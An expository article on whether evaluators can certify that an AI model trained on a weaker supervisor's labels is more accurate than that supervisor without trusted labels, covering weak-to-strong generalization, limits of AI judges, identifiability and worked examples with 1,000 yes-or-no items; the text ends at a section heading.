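# Certifying that an AI student outperforms its supervisor without ground-truth labels

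## What is being certified, and what evidence could certify it?

Most machine-learning systems learn from labels, which are answers that a person or another program has attached to example questions. The supervisor provides the labels, and the student is the model that learns from them. Usually the supervisor knows more than the student. The student trains on some of the labels, and an evaluator grades its answers against the rest. This arrangement stops working once the student becomes more capable than the supervisor. Some of the student's disagreements with the supervisor are then mistakes and others are corrections, and an evaluator who has only the supervisor's labels cannot tell which are which. Certification is the problem of showing, without any other labels, that the student is now more accurate than the supervisor.

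A student can outperform the teacher whose answers it learned to reproduce, and this finding is an old one. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, trace it to psychology, where Goldberg reported in 1970 that simple models fitted to experts' predictions could predict better than the experts. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied the effect in language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned large models on the answers of much smaller ones, and the large models consistently did better than their teachers. Part of the reason may be that a large model has already learned most of the relevant skill in its earlier training, so the labels only have to bring it out. A student also need not copy every error. When a tired doctor misreads scans at the end of a long shift, nothing in the scans predicts the mistakes, so a student that sees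 only the scans has little to imitate. The student will, however, learn a consistent mistake, such as always taking one harmless shadow for a tumour.

In such experiments, somebody always has the true labels. Burns and colleagues used them to score their students. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents look for better training methods and kept the true labels on a separate server that returned only scores. The weak model in these studies stands in for people, and the strong one for models that people may have to oversee, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains. Those people could not score models this way on tasks where the models exceed them, because, as Burns and colleagues note, nobody will have the true labels.

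Something close to this already happens in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations, marking each answer against a solution from the expert who contributed the problem. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right in the final marking, up from a lower score in the first. When the organisers asked the experts about several of the apparent errors, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own work, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

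In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. They had physicists re-examine questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently got wrong. On three benchmarks built from public material, the model was at fault in 4 of 152 cases. In the other 148, the question or its answer key was defective, or the grading program had marked a correct answer wrong, for instance P/(3√6) where the key had the equal expression √6P/18. The physicists looked only at questions on which the grader had marked every attempt wrong, so they would have missed any mistake that the model shared with the key.

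### Accuracy, agreement and labels

The accuracy of a labeller, human or machine, is the share of items on which its answer matches the true one. The agreement rate of two labellers is the share of items on which they give the same answer. The items on which they differ make up the disagreement set. The agreement rate can be computed from the two labellers' answers alone, whereas accuracy also requires the true answers. Two labellers who always answer yes agree on every item, even if many of their answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues use the term "oracle accuracy" for accuracy measured against the true answers, because many benchmarks have reported agreement with human annotators as accuracy.

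Weak labels are answers from the supervisor, or from labellers no better than it, and some are wrong. Trusted labels, often called "ground truth" or "clean labels", are answers that the evaluator accepts as correct and keeps out of the student's training. Accepting an answer is a human judgement and can be mistaken, as it was with the physics answer keys, which were trusted until somebody checked them and found errors.

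The requirement about training guards against memorisation. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) studies what an evaluator can learn from only a model's answers to test items it may have seen before. Talwar proves that, trivial cases aside, accurate evaluation is then possible if and only if a few distinct items account for nearly everything the model will face. A transit agency's chatbot may come close to that condition, because its users repeatedly ask the price of a monthly pass, and a memorised answer gives them what they need. When questions vary and seldom recur, a memorised answer to one is poor evidence of how well the model will answer the next.

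A certificate is a procedure that may declare the student better than its supervisor. Under stated assumptions, the chance that it does so wrongly has a known limit. If that limit is 5% and the student is no better than its supervisor, the procedure will declare it better at most 5% of the time over repeated use. This does not mean that a certified student has a 95% probability of being better, and the limit is guaranteed only if the assumptions hold.

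A refutation shows that the student cannot be better than the supervisor, given the observations and the stated assumptions. Refutations start from disagreements between the two. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both be entirely correct, whereas two who agree on every item must have equal scores, which could take any value. If the evaluator knew that the supervisor was right on every item, a single disagreement would refute the claim that the student is better. Observations that would merely be unlikely if the student were better are weaker evidence and do not refute the claim. Failing to refute the claim does not certify it.

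### Better on average

Whether a student outperforms its supervisor is a separate question from whether it is accurate enough for some purpose, though people who ask the first sometimes want to know the second. A student that is right on 55% of a set of very hard yes-or-no items outperforms a supervisor that is right on 52%, but it may still be useless. A student that scores 95% is accurate enough for many jobs but worse than a supervisor that scores 97%.

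Others want to know whether the student is right on a particular item, such as one patient's scan. Being better on average is a poor guide to that. If a student is right on 60% of the yes-or-no items where it and the supervisor disagree, siding with the student on all of them beats siding with the supervisor, but still gives the wrong answer on 40% of them. The student may also be better overall but worse on a recognisable kind of item, such as cases of a rare disease.

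The claim to be certified is that the student's accuracy over a whole set of items is higher than the supervisor's. An evaluator could in principle establish this without learning either accuracy, since only the difference matters. The result depends on the set, because a student can lead on one mix of items and trail on another. It also depends on what the student is compared with. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, distinguish between beating the supervision the student actually learned from, beating the best single supervisor available, and matching a student that learned from clean labels, and they prove that none of these implies another. Accuracy also counts every error equally, so a student that makes fewer but more serious errors than its supervisor would pass. Anyone who cares about severity has to measure it separately.

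### More data and different data

When an evaluator is unsure which of two labellers is better, collecting more answers from both may help, depending on where the uncertainty comes from.

Suppose a household has two bathroom scales. Each varies by a few hundred grams from one weighing to the next, and one reads two kilos more than the other on average. The variation is sampling error, which shrinks with repeated weighing. Averaging ten weighings cuts it to about a third, and averaging a thousand makes it negligible. The household then knows almost exactly how far apart the scales are, but not which one is right, or whether either is. A person who reads 70 kilos on one scale and 72 on the other might weigh 70, with the second scale two kilos high, or 72, with the first two kilos low, or 71, with both off by one. All three possibilities would produce the same readings, however many weighings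 the household takes.

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of what one observes determines it, so that unlimited data would reveal it. The true weight in this example is non-identifiable. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who brought the term into his field in 1949. Koopmans imagined an investigator who has the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply. Whatever this investigator still would not know is an identification problem. Identification is often the larger difficulty in applied research, according to Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*.

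In intermediate cases, the evidence narrows the answer without settling it, which economists call partial identification. If the household knows that neither scale is off by more than three kilos, the reading of 70 puts the true weight between 67 and 73, and the reading of 72 puts it between 69 and 75, so the true weight must be between 69 and 73. Further weighings on the same two scales will not narrow this range once the wobble has averaged out.

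The household could resolve this by relying on a stronger assumption, such as the maker's guarantee that the newer scale is accurate to half a kilo, or by collecting a new kind of data, such as each scale's reading for a dumbbell of known weight. Manski concludes more generally that only stronger assumptions or new kinds of data, not more of the same data, relieve an identification problem.

### Where the evidence can come from

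The student and supervisor are much like the two scales, and the possible evidence falls into the same three categories: the predictions themselves, assumptions about how errors arise, and trusted labels.

Predictions are the easiest evidence to collect. When both labellers are machines, an evaluator can get their answers to as many new items as the budget allows and measure precisely how often, and on what sort of item, they differ. But these measurements don't identify which labeller is better. Li and Cai construct two situations that produce identical unlabelled observations but require opposite decisions about the supervisors, so no number of these observations could help an evaluator choose. Their setting uses numerical targets and squared error, but the same difficulty arises with yes-or-no answers.

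Assumptions about errors can make up for missing labels, but only for readers who accept them. Xu and colleagues certify some language classifiers as better than the average human annotator without any true labels, by assuming, among other things, that annotators tend to be right on the same items. They could test their assumptions on artificial tasks where a rule generates the correct answer. The natural-language tasks that interested them had no such rule, so the certification there depends on the reader finding the assumptions plausible. Manski describes a trade-off between the strength of the assumptions and the strength of the findings. Weak assumptions can win wide agreement but generally yield only a range, while a precise conclusion may rest on an assumption that others reject. For a student and its supervisor, the disputed assumption is usually about how often the two are wrong together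 and whether the student's departures from its supervisor are mostly improvements.

Trusted labels are direct evidence of which labeller is right. An evaluator who has enough of them, on a fair sample of items, needs no theory of how the labellers err. But trusted labels are scarce. A typical problem in Chandra and colleagues' collection would take a world expert up to about a day, and if the student outperforms every expert, there may be nobody who can provide them.

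The sources can also be combined. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats an AI judge's verdicts as noisy labels. It uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction, and uses those estimates in a test on a much larger unlabelled set. The test limits the chance of passing a model that should fail. Without the trusted labels, it would have to rely on an assumption about the judge's error rates.

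### One thousand items

Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no items with 80% accuracy, getting 800 right and 200 wrong. A student that learned from the supervisor's labels answers the same items and gives the supervisor's answer on 740. The agreement rate is therefore 74%, and the disagreement set contains 260 items.

The evaluator has both lists of answers and knows the supervisor's accuracy, perhaps from an earlier test on similar material. This assumption is generous, since in practice the supervisor's accuracy may be uncertain too. The evaluator does not know which 200 of the supervisor's answers are wrong and initially has no trusted label for any item.

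The student and supervisor give the same answer on the 740 items where they agree, so these items add equally to both scores. On each of the other 260, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two possible answers. The student is therefore more accurate if and only if it is right on more than 130 of those 260.

If the 1,000 items are a random sample from a larger population, the 74% has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. With a million items, the margin would be less than a tenth of a point. Machine answers are easy enough to generate that an evaluator can remove nearly all of this sampling error. The evaluator still needs to know whether the student's share of the disagreements is above one half, and what in the two lists of answers, in defensible assumptions about errors, or in a modest number of trusted labels could establish that.

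## What does a score against the supervisor's own labels measure?

An evaluator who has only the supervisor's labels will usually start by using them as the answer key, which takes no extra work. In the running example, the student's score of 74% is just its agreement rate with the supervisor.

The supervisor scores 100% against its own labels, so no student can score higher, however good it is. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly, errors included, would also score 100%, although it would be right on only 80% of the items. A student that got every item right would score 80%, because it would be marked wrong on each of the supervisor's 200 mistakes.

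Students with the same score can also differ in accuracy. The perfect student scores 80% because it differs from the supervisor on the 200 items the supervisor got wrong. A student that repeats those 200 mistakes and differs on 200 items the supervisor got right also scores 80%, but it is right on only 600 items.

### When better students get lower scores

Scoring several students against the supervisor's labels can rank them in the exact reverse of their true order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this in its first proposition, for yes-or-no items and a group of students that are right wherever the supervisor (the paper's "judge") is right, and sometimes where it is wrong.

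To see why, split the items into those the judge gets right and those it gets wrong. On the first group, every student is right too, so every student matches the judge and collects the same marks. On the second group, there is only one wrong answer available, so a student matches the judge only by making the same mistake. All of a student's errors fall in this second group, and each one earns it a mark. Therefore:

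score = judge's accuracy + (1 − student's accuracy)

The judge's accuracy is the same for every student, so only the errors make their scores differ, and the student with more errors gets the higher score. The middle column of this table shows the calculation for a judge that is right on 80% of items.

| Student's accuracy | Score if the student is right wherever the judge is | Score if the student's errors are unrelated to the judge's |
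|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 85% | 77% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

In the right-hand column, the student is equally likely to err whether or not the judge does. A student with 90% accuracy then matches the judge on 74% of items, because both are right on 72% and both are wrong on 2%. The score now rises with the student's accuracy, but only by 0.6 of a point for each extra point.

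A judge with errors of this kind can rank models well without being very accurate. Dorner and colleagues simulated one that gave the correct answer to multiple-choice questions only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. The ranking of real models stayed almost unchanged. A ranking's reliability depends on which items the judge gets wrong, and that can't be determined from the score. A student with 90% accuracy scores 90% in one column and 74% in the other.

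Real models probably fall somewhere between the two. The middle column deserves serious consideration because Mania and Sra observed in 2020 that when one classifier beats another on real data, it also gets right most of what the weaker one got right.

### How accurate the judge would have to be

The second proposition makes no assumption about which items the students get right. The judge marks each of a student's answers "correct" or "incorrect". Let *r* be the rate at which these verdicts match the truth. On yes-or-no items, *r* is the judge's own accuracy. With more options it can be higher, because when the judge and the student choose different wrong answers, the judge correctly marks the student wrong.

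The judge is wrong on a share 1 − *r* of the answers. If it passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones, these errors partly cancel in the student's score. At worst, all the errors go in the same direction. Dorner and colleagues prove that the score can then be too high by the full 1 − *r* if the student's accuracy is at most *r*, or too low by the same amount if the student's error rate is at most *r*.

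One student's score may be too high by 1 − *r* while another's is too low by 1 − *r*. The scores are therefore guaranteed to rank two students correctly only if their true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 40 points for a judge with 80% accuracy. The perfect student and the student right on 60%, who both scored 80%, differ by exactly 40 points.

Leading models often differ by only a point or two. The order of two models that are two points apart is guaranteed only if the judge's verdicts on each model are right more than 99% of the time. For a gap of one point, they must be right more than 99.5% of the time. On yes-or-no items, the guarantee never covers two students that both outperform the judge, because their accuracies both lie between *r* and 100%. They are therefore at most 1 − *r* apart, and the guarantee requires a gap twice that size.

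This is a worst case, and a judge may do much better. If it overrated or underrated every student by the same amount, it would still rank them correctly. But collecting more of the same data would not help an evaluator find out whether the judge is better than the worst case.

### Rankings of real models

Dorner and colleagues gave two demonstrations in 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In the first, which was semi-synthetic, GPT-4 judged Claude Sonnet and a series of fictitious better models, which the researchers made by changing some of Claude's wrong answers to right ones. In the second, Llama-3-70B judged the ten real models that then led the exam on HELM, a public leaderboard. GPT-4 itself answered 84% of the exam questions correctly, and Llama 79%. Both judges got the order badly wrong, though Llama's ranking was not a complete reversal.

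The ceiling also appears with a wider range of judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of the most accurate model from each of several companies as the key for grading the other models on HELM. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it shared. When a more accurate model correctly answered a question that the judge had got wrong, the judge marked it wrong, so it underrated those models. This narrows the gap between the scores of strong and weak students and, if the effect is large enough, reverses their order.

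Newer judges that read a student's reasoning can also be wrong. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B grade two smaller models on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam. The judges saw each student's reasoning but not its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind and Gemma 4's put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges marked about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct responses as wrong, compared with less than 3% of Qwen's.

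These judges were larger models than the students, so the ceiling effect does not explain this result. It shows that a ranking can reverse when the judge is stricter with one student than with another. In law, by contrast, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's responses when 33% were correct, and 70% of Qwen's when 31% were. Both scores were about 39 points too high, so the gap between them was almost exactly right. Fiedler calls this a coincidence, and an evaluator without trusted labels could not have distinguished it from the biology result.

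The choice of judge can matter more than the number of verdicts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, choose between pairs of chatbot responses that a human user had already voted on. They compared each judge's ranking of nine chatbots with the ranking from the votes, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation ranged from 0.89 for two of the judges to 0.17 for Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Three of the five judges failed to settle on the voters' preference for at least a quarter of the chatbot pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts on each pair.

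Adding a second judge from another company exposed most of Luna's wrong conclusions. But the two judges closest to the voters each reached only one wrong conclusion, and it was the same one, so comparing them did not reveal it. The votes record which response users preferred, not which was correct, so a judge that disagrees with them may sometimes be right. The study does show that changing the judge can produce quite different rankings from the same responses.

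### When judging is easier than answering

However, a supervisor may recognise a good answer without knowing the answer beforehand. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take a very long time, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to check. In such cases, a supervisor could correctly judge answers it would never have found, and *r* would be far higher than its own accuracy. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge this exception to their pessimism about judges.

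It does not help with bare yes-or-no answers like those in the running example. If the student answers yes, the supervisor has to decide whether yes is correct, which is the question it started with. To do better, the supervisor needs more to check, such as a calculation or a proof.

With proofs, the advantage of judging over solving can be large, but mostly for strong judges. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians mark every step of 200 solutions that three leading models had written to competition problems, most of which required proofs. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct. When it judged whole solutions, its success rates on correct and incorrect ones averaged 78%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 averaged 59% and Llama 3.3 70B 57%. The weaker judges tended to mark nearly every step correct, and a judge that passes everything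 gives all students the same perfect score.

For questions with short answers, the evidence on whether checking is easier than answering is mixed. *UQ* (2025) tested models on expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. As models became more capable, their accuracy at checking answers rose faster than their accuracy at producing them. But a checker that rejected everything would also have high accuracy if most of the answers were wrong. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that checking without a reference answer was almost as hard as answering on MMLU-Pro and MATH, a set of competition problems. Smaller models were worse at checking, which is a problem when the supervisor is the smaller model.

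The judge's method also matters. *S2J* (2025) has the judge solve a problem before assessing other answers to it. This should help if the judge can solve the problem, but otherwise it may compare the student's answer with its own wrong one, which brings back the ceiling.

Judges may also rely on how an answer sounds. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave judges pairs of answers to maths problems. When only one answer was correct, the judges' success rate sometimes approached 100% if that answer came from the generally better model, but was often below 20% if it came from the generally worse one. Simple features of the writing predicted 70 to 75% of the verdicts. The judges still reliably identified which model was better on average, so this bias is not always a handicap. But an evaluator who depends on it assumes that the more accurate model will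 also be the more convincing one.

The strongest evidence in favour of judges comes from *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). An AI judge compared how newer and older models had solved the same tasks, using only correct solutions. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how capable the newer models would be on harder tasks. Across 16 models, the average squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as capable as the average older one. The predictions did not get worse as new models moved further ahead of the best older one.

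This method needed true answers both to select the correct solutions and to measure the older models' capability. It also failed in maths when the new models differed most from the old, which is when an evaluator would most have wanted a reliable comparison. Judges from late 2024 badly underrated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A judge can fairly compare the student with the supervisor when its checks are nearly free of error, as with the prime factors, or when its errors favour neither side. It must also assess both sets of answers by the same procedure and be able to find the supervisor's mistakes. For most tasks, only trusted labels can show whether a judge meets these conditions. Trusted labels can also correct the judge's bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the student, its verdicts can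 at best halve the number of trusted labels needed to measure the student's accuracy.

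## Can unlabelled predictions show which of the two is more accurate?

An evaluator without a reliable judge can still compare the two labellers' answers, but the comparison will not show which is more accurate unless the evaluator also assumes something about the true answers.

### Only the disagreements count

Since shared answers add equally to both scores, the student's lead depends only on the disagreements:

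student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy = share of items only the student gets right − share only the supervisor gets right

On yes-or-no items, let *d* be the disagreement rate and *q* the share of disagreements that the student wins, so that the supervisor wins the rest. Only the student is right on a share *dq* of all items, and only the supervisor on a share *d*(1 − *q*). Therefore:

student's lead = *dq* − *d*(1 − *q*) = *d*(2*q* − 1)

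In the running example, *d* is 0.26, so a student that wins 60% of the disagreements leads by 5.2 percentage points, and one that wins 40% trails by 5.2. The evaluator can calculate *d* from unlabelled predictions, but not *q*, the share of disagreements the student wins.

Under some measures of performance, the cases on which two classifiers agree can still affect which one does better. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, ran 108 comparisons between classifiers on nine datasets. Labels for the cases where the classifiers disagreed were enough to settle every comparison of accuracy, but none of the comparisons under a measure that penalises confident errors more heavily.

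*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two classifiers label ten items. Both answer yes to three items and no to four. On the other three, the first classifier always answers yes and the second always answers no, and the correct answer is yes for only one of them. The second classifier therefore gets one more item right overall, whatever the correct answers to the seven shared items are. Its rank on F1, a score that balances missed yeses against false ones, does depend on those seven. If all the shared answers are right, its F1 is higher, at 0.86 against 0.80. If six of them are wrong, its F1 can be lower, at 0 against 0.20.

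### Two worlds with the same answers

Suppose that 600 of the 740 answers the student and supervisor share in the running example are right. If the student is also right on all 260 disagreements, it scores 86% and the supervisor 60%. If the supervisor is right on all 260 instead, the scores are reversed. The evaluator sees the same two lists of answers in both cases. Intermediate cases are also possible, so *q* could be anything from 0 to 1.

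Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *Sharp Target-Domain Certificates for Quantum-Kernel Advantage under Distribution Shift*. Without labels, one fixed classifier's lead over another can lie anywhere between −*d* and *d*, and no narrower range is valid without further assumptions. They conclude that disagreement alone cannot identify the more accurate classifier.

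One study compared classifiers based on simulated quantum computations with 115 conventional ones, on tasks such as detecting malware and network attacks. In one comparison, the predictions alone were consistent with the quantum classifier being 8.8 points more accurate than the best conventional one, but the labels showed that it was 6.6 points less accurate. The predictions were consistent with a quantum lead in all 16 comparisons, but the labels showed that the quantum classifier was behind in 15. That is not very surprising when the comparison is with the best of 115 classifiers, but the predictions alone could not have established it.

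Any statistical test receives the same lists in both worlds, so it declares the student better equally often in both, even if it uses random numbers. If a certificate may declare the student better at most 5% of the time in the world where the supervisor wins every disagreement, it also does so at most 5% of the time in the world where the student wins them all.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Here the power cannot exceed the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 5%, for example, the evaluator could do just as well by ignoring the lists and reporting a difference at random 5% of the time.

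This limit is derived from the definition of a certificate, but the key step is established. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for classifiers that return several plausible labels instead of one. The paper constructs two populations with identical inputs but different hidden labels. A rule that has no labels from either population behaves identically in both, so to be reliable in both, it must return more labels than necessary in one of them.

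### When the supervisor's accuracy is known

In the running example, the evaluator also knows that the supervisor is right on 800 of the 1,000 items. This rules out the world where the student wins all 260 disagreements, because the supervisor makes only 200 errors. If the student wins *w* disagreements, it gains *w* correct answers relative to the supervisor and loses 260 − *w*:

student's correct answers = 800 + *w* − (260 − *w*) = 540 + 2*w*

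Since *w* can be anything from 0 to 200, the student's accuracy can be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

| Disagreements the student wins | Errors the two share | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 54% |
| 125 | 75 | 79% |
| 130 | 70 | 80% |
| 135 | 65 | 81% |
| 200 | 0 | 94% |

Every row is consistent with the same lists and the same supervisor accuracy, so the student would pass a test for being better equally often in every row. The limit on the test's power therefore still applies.

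*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) studies the general problem for models trained on weak labels. Even an evaluator who knows exactly how the weak labels relate to the true ones cannot, in general, work out the trained model's accuracy. The paper gives a method for calculating upper and lower bounds instead. In practice, the method estimates the relationship between weak and true labels with a statistical model, which has its own assumptions.

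Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test, such as a rapid antigen test, against an older test that also makes mistakes. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) notes that researchers commonly treat the older test as perfect.

Knowing the supervisor's accuracy and the agreement rate separately for each answer can narrow the range of possible accuracies for the student. Suppose the supervisor answers yes 500 times and no 500 times, and is right on 80% of each. If the student agrees with 450 of the yeses and 290 of the noes, the overall agreement rate is still 74%. But the student can now be right in at most 50 disagreements over the yeses, because there are only 50, and at most 100 over the noes, because the supervisor makes only 100 errors there. The student's highest possible accuracy falls from 94% to 84%,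 while the lowest is still 54%.

Knowing where the supervisor is usually wrong could show which of the two is more accurate. If the supervisor were right on only 30% of a recognisable kind of item, a student that reversed the supervisor's answers on those items and copied the rest would certainly be more accurate. But to know the supervisor's accuracy on such items, the evaluator would need trusted labels for them, or an assumption that replaces those labels.

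### More than two possible answers

When there are more than two possible answers, the student and supervisor can disagree and both be wrong. The student's lead in accuracy is then *d*, the fraction of items on which they disagree, times the difference between the share of disagreements the student gets right and the share the supervisor gets right. These shares may add up to less than one.

A student can therefore be more accurate than its supervisor without being right in most of their disagreements. If the two disagree on 26% of examples, and in those cases the student is right 30% of the time, the supervisor 20% and neither 50%, the student's overall accuracy is 2.6 percentage points higher.

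The extra possibility gives the evaluator two unknown shares to find instead of one, and it does not narrow the range of possible leads. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues prove that the lead can still lie anywhere from −*d* to *d*, because the true answers could all match the student's or all match the supervisor's. If the supervisor is right on 80% of the items, the student's accuracy can still be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

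### More of the same evidence

Collecting more answers gives the evaluator a better estimate of *d*, but no information about *q*. Talwar proves a related result for an evaluator who has some trusted labels and can ask a model unlimited further questions. If more than one rule for the true answers fits the labels, the evaluator's error cannot fall to zero, however many unlabelled answers the model gives. The model may have learned one of these rules, and it would give the same answers whether or not that rule was true.

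Talwar also shows how an assumption can make the extra answers useful. Suppose each item is a row of randomly set on-off switches, and the true answer depends on whether an odd number of switches in some unknown group are on. The true answer for any row then follows from the true answers for two other rows that combine to produce it. The evaluator can choose a row with a trusted label, ask the model about many such pairs, and compare what its answers imply for the chosen row with that label. A model that has memorised the labelled rows but follows a wrong rule elsewhere will fail this check. The evaluator must know the form of the rule and still needs trusted labels.

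An evaluator who can reliably tell the right answer by reading an item is a source of trusted labels. For any other evaluator, reading the items helps more than counting answers only under some assumption about how the items relate to the true answers.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider an evaluator who has labelled data from a familiar setting but only unlabelled data from a new one. They show that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new setting is identifiable only when the evaluator's data and assumptions determine how the true labels there depend on the inputs, so estimating its accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

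Confidence scores have the same limitation. If the student is 95% confident on the disagreements and the supervisor 60%, the student may be right, or it may be overconfident. If both were calibrated, so that answers given with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time, for example, the comparison would be easy because each model's average confidence would equal its accuracy. But whether a model is calibrated depends on the true answers. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, especially on unfamiliar data.

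Confidence can still be useful in practice. Garg and colleagues use it to predict a model's accuracy in a new setting from its accuracy in a familiar one. If the model is 80% accurate in the familiar setting, they find the confidence level that 80% of its answers there exceed. If 70% of its answers in the new setting exceed that level, they predict an accuracy of 70%. Across a range of image and language datasets, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the same confidence level will work in the new setting, and they acknowledge that it must fail for some kinds of change.

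Scores can also fail to show which answers to trust. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied software that ranks a patient's possible diseases. A doctor might trust the first suggestion when its score is high, or when there is a large gap between its score and the second's. They construct two cases with identical scores and the same overall accuracy. In the first case, the half of the first suggestions with the largest gaps are all correct, but only 50% of the half with the highest scores are. In the second case, these figures are reversed. The doctor therefore could not work out which method to use from the scores alone, though the proof does not cover methods that also use the patient's findings.

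Collecting answers from more models does not by itself show whether the student or the supervisor is more accurate, because the true answers could still match either one's. If a hundred other models agree with the student, they may all be right, or they may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. Their agreement becomes informative if the evaluator can assume, for instance, that the models make errors independently.

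Chen and colleagues train a group of models to check another model and treat disagreements as probable errors. This gave better accuracy estimates than earlier methods on a wide range of tasks. Their guarantee assumes that the checking models are right on nearly all the items the original model gets right. It also assumes that, on the original model's undetected errors, the checking models are either right or divided among themselves. If they repeat the original model's mistakes, the method overestimates that model's accuracy.

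Adding models to the comparison can lower the upper limit on how far one model might lead. When Fernández-Barrios and colleagues doubled the number of conventional classifiers from 30 to 60, the median upper limit on the quantum classifier's lead over the best of them fell from 4.2 points to 3.4. Increasing the number to 115 did not lower it further. Adding more conventional classifiers could never have proved that the quantum classifier was ahead, because the true answers might have matched all of one conventional classifier's predictions.

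### Is the worst case realistic?

The argument holds without the extreme case in which a capable student loses every disagreement with a weaker supervisor, which an evaluator may reasonably dismiss as contrived. A student that wins 125 of the 260 disagreements has 79% accuracy, and one that wins 135 has 81%. Both results are ordinary, and both are consistent with the same lists of predictions. To certify the student, the evaluator has to rule out every case in which it wins 130 or fewer, including those close to 130.

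Garg and colleagues also argue that the problem arises in realistic settings. In their example, two common assumptions about how data have changed imply different error rates for the same classifier. Which of two labellers is better can similarly depend on which assumption holds.

In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients have a certain illness. A cough affects 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the others, so 75% of the patients who cough are ill, compared with 12.5% of those who don't. Later, the share of patients who cough has risen from 60% to 84%, and nobody has confirmed any of the new diagnoses yet. One doctor diagnoses the illness in every patient who coughs, and another diagnoses it in everybody, so they disagree about the 16% who don't cough.

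The same coughs and diagnoses fit two explanations, and which doctor is more accurate depends on which explanation is true. One possibility is that more patients cough, but a cough is as good a sign of the illness as before. The doctor who goes by the cough is then right 77% of the time, and the doctor who diagnoses everybody is right 65% of the time. The other possibility is that the illness has spread, but ill patients cough as often as they used to, and so do healthy patients. Then 90% of the patients are ill, so the doctor who diagnoses everybody is right 90% of the time, and the doctor who goes by the cough is right 88% of the time. Researchers routinely make both kinds of assumption.

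The two-worlds argument limits where evidence of the student's superiority can come from, but it can still be reasonable to believe that the student is better. If students outperformed their supervisors in 18 of 20 similar projects that had true labels, an evaluator might estimate about a 90% chance that the new student does too. That estimate rests on the trusted labels from those projects and on the assumption that the new project resembles them. Even a million unlabelled answers would not raise it to near-certainty.

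*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) analyses this situation in Bayesian terms. An investigator starts with a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before seeing the data. In one example, 787 people were tested for HIV, with 52 positive results, 699 negative and 36 missing. Depending on the missing results, between 6.6% and 11.2% of the group had the virus. The figure is about 6.9% if the missing results resemble the others, but the recorded results cannot confirm that they do. For any given share of missing results, the investigator's beliefs about what those results would have shown stay the same as in the prior.

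The disagreement rate can change an evaluator's opinion of the student only if the evaluator already has a belief about how disagreement relates to accuracy. For example, an evaluator who expects students that often disagree with their supervisors to be less accurate will lose some confidence in the student on seeing a disagreement rate of 26%.

These effects can also be accidental. Gustafson compared a model that assumed the HIV results were missing at random with one that did not, using a neutral-looking prior for each. The data favoured the model with the assumption by nearly four to one, even though the assumption is well known to be untestable. This happened because the other model's prior gave less weight to so few results being missing. If unlabelled answers alone raise the probability a statistical model assigns to the student being more accurate, the evaluator should check whether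 the prior is responsible.

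## Can unlabelled predictions at least refute a claim of superiority?

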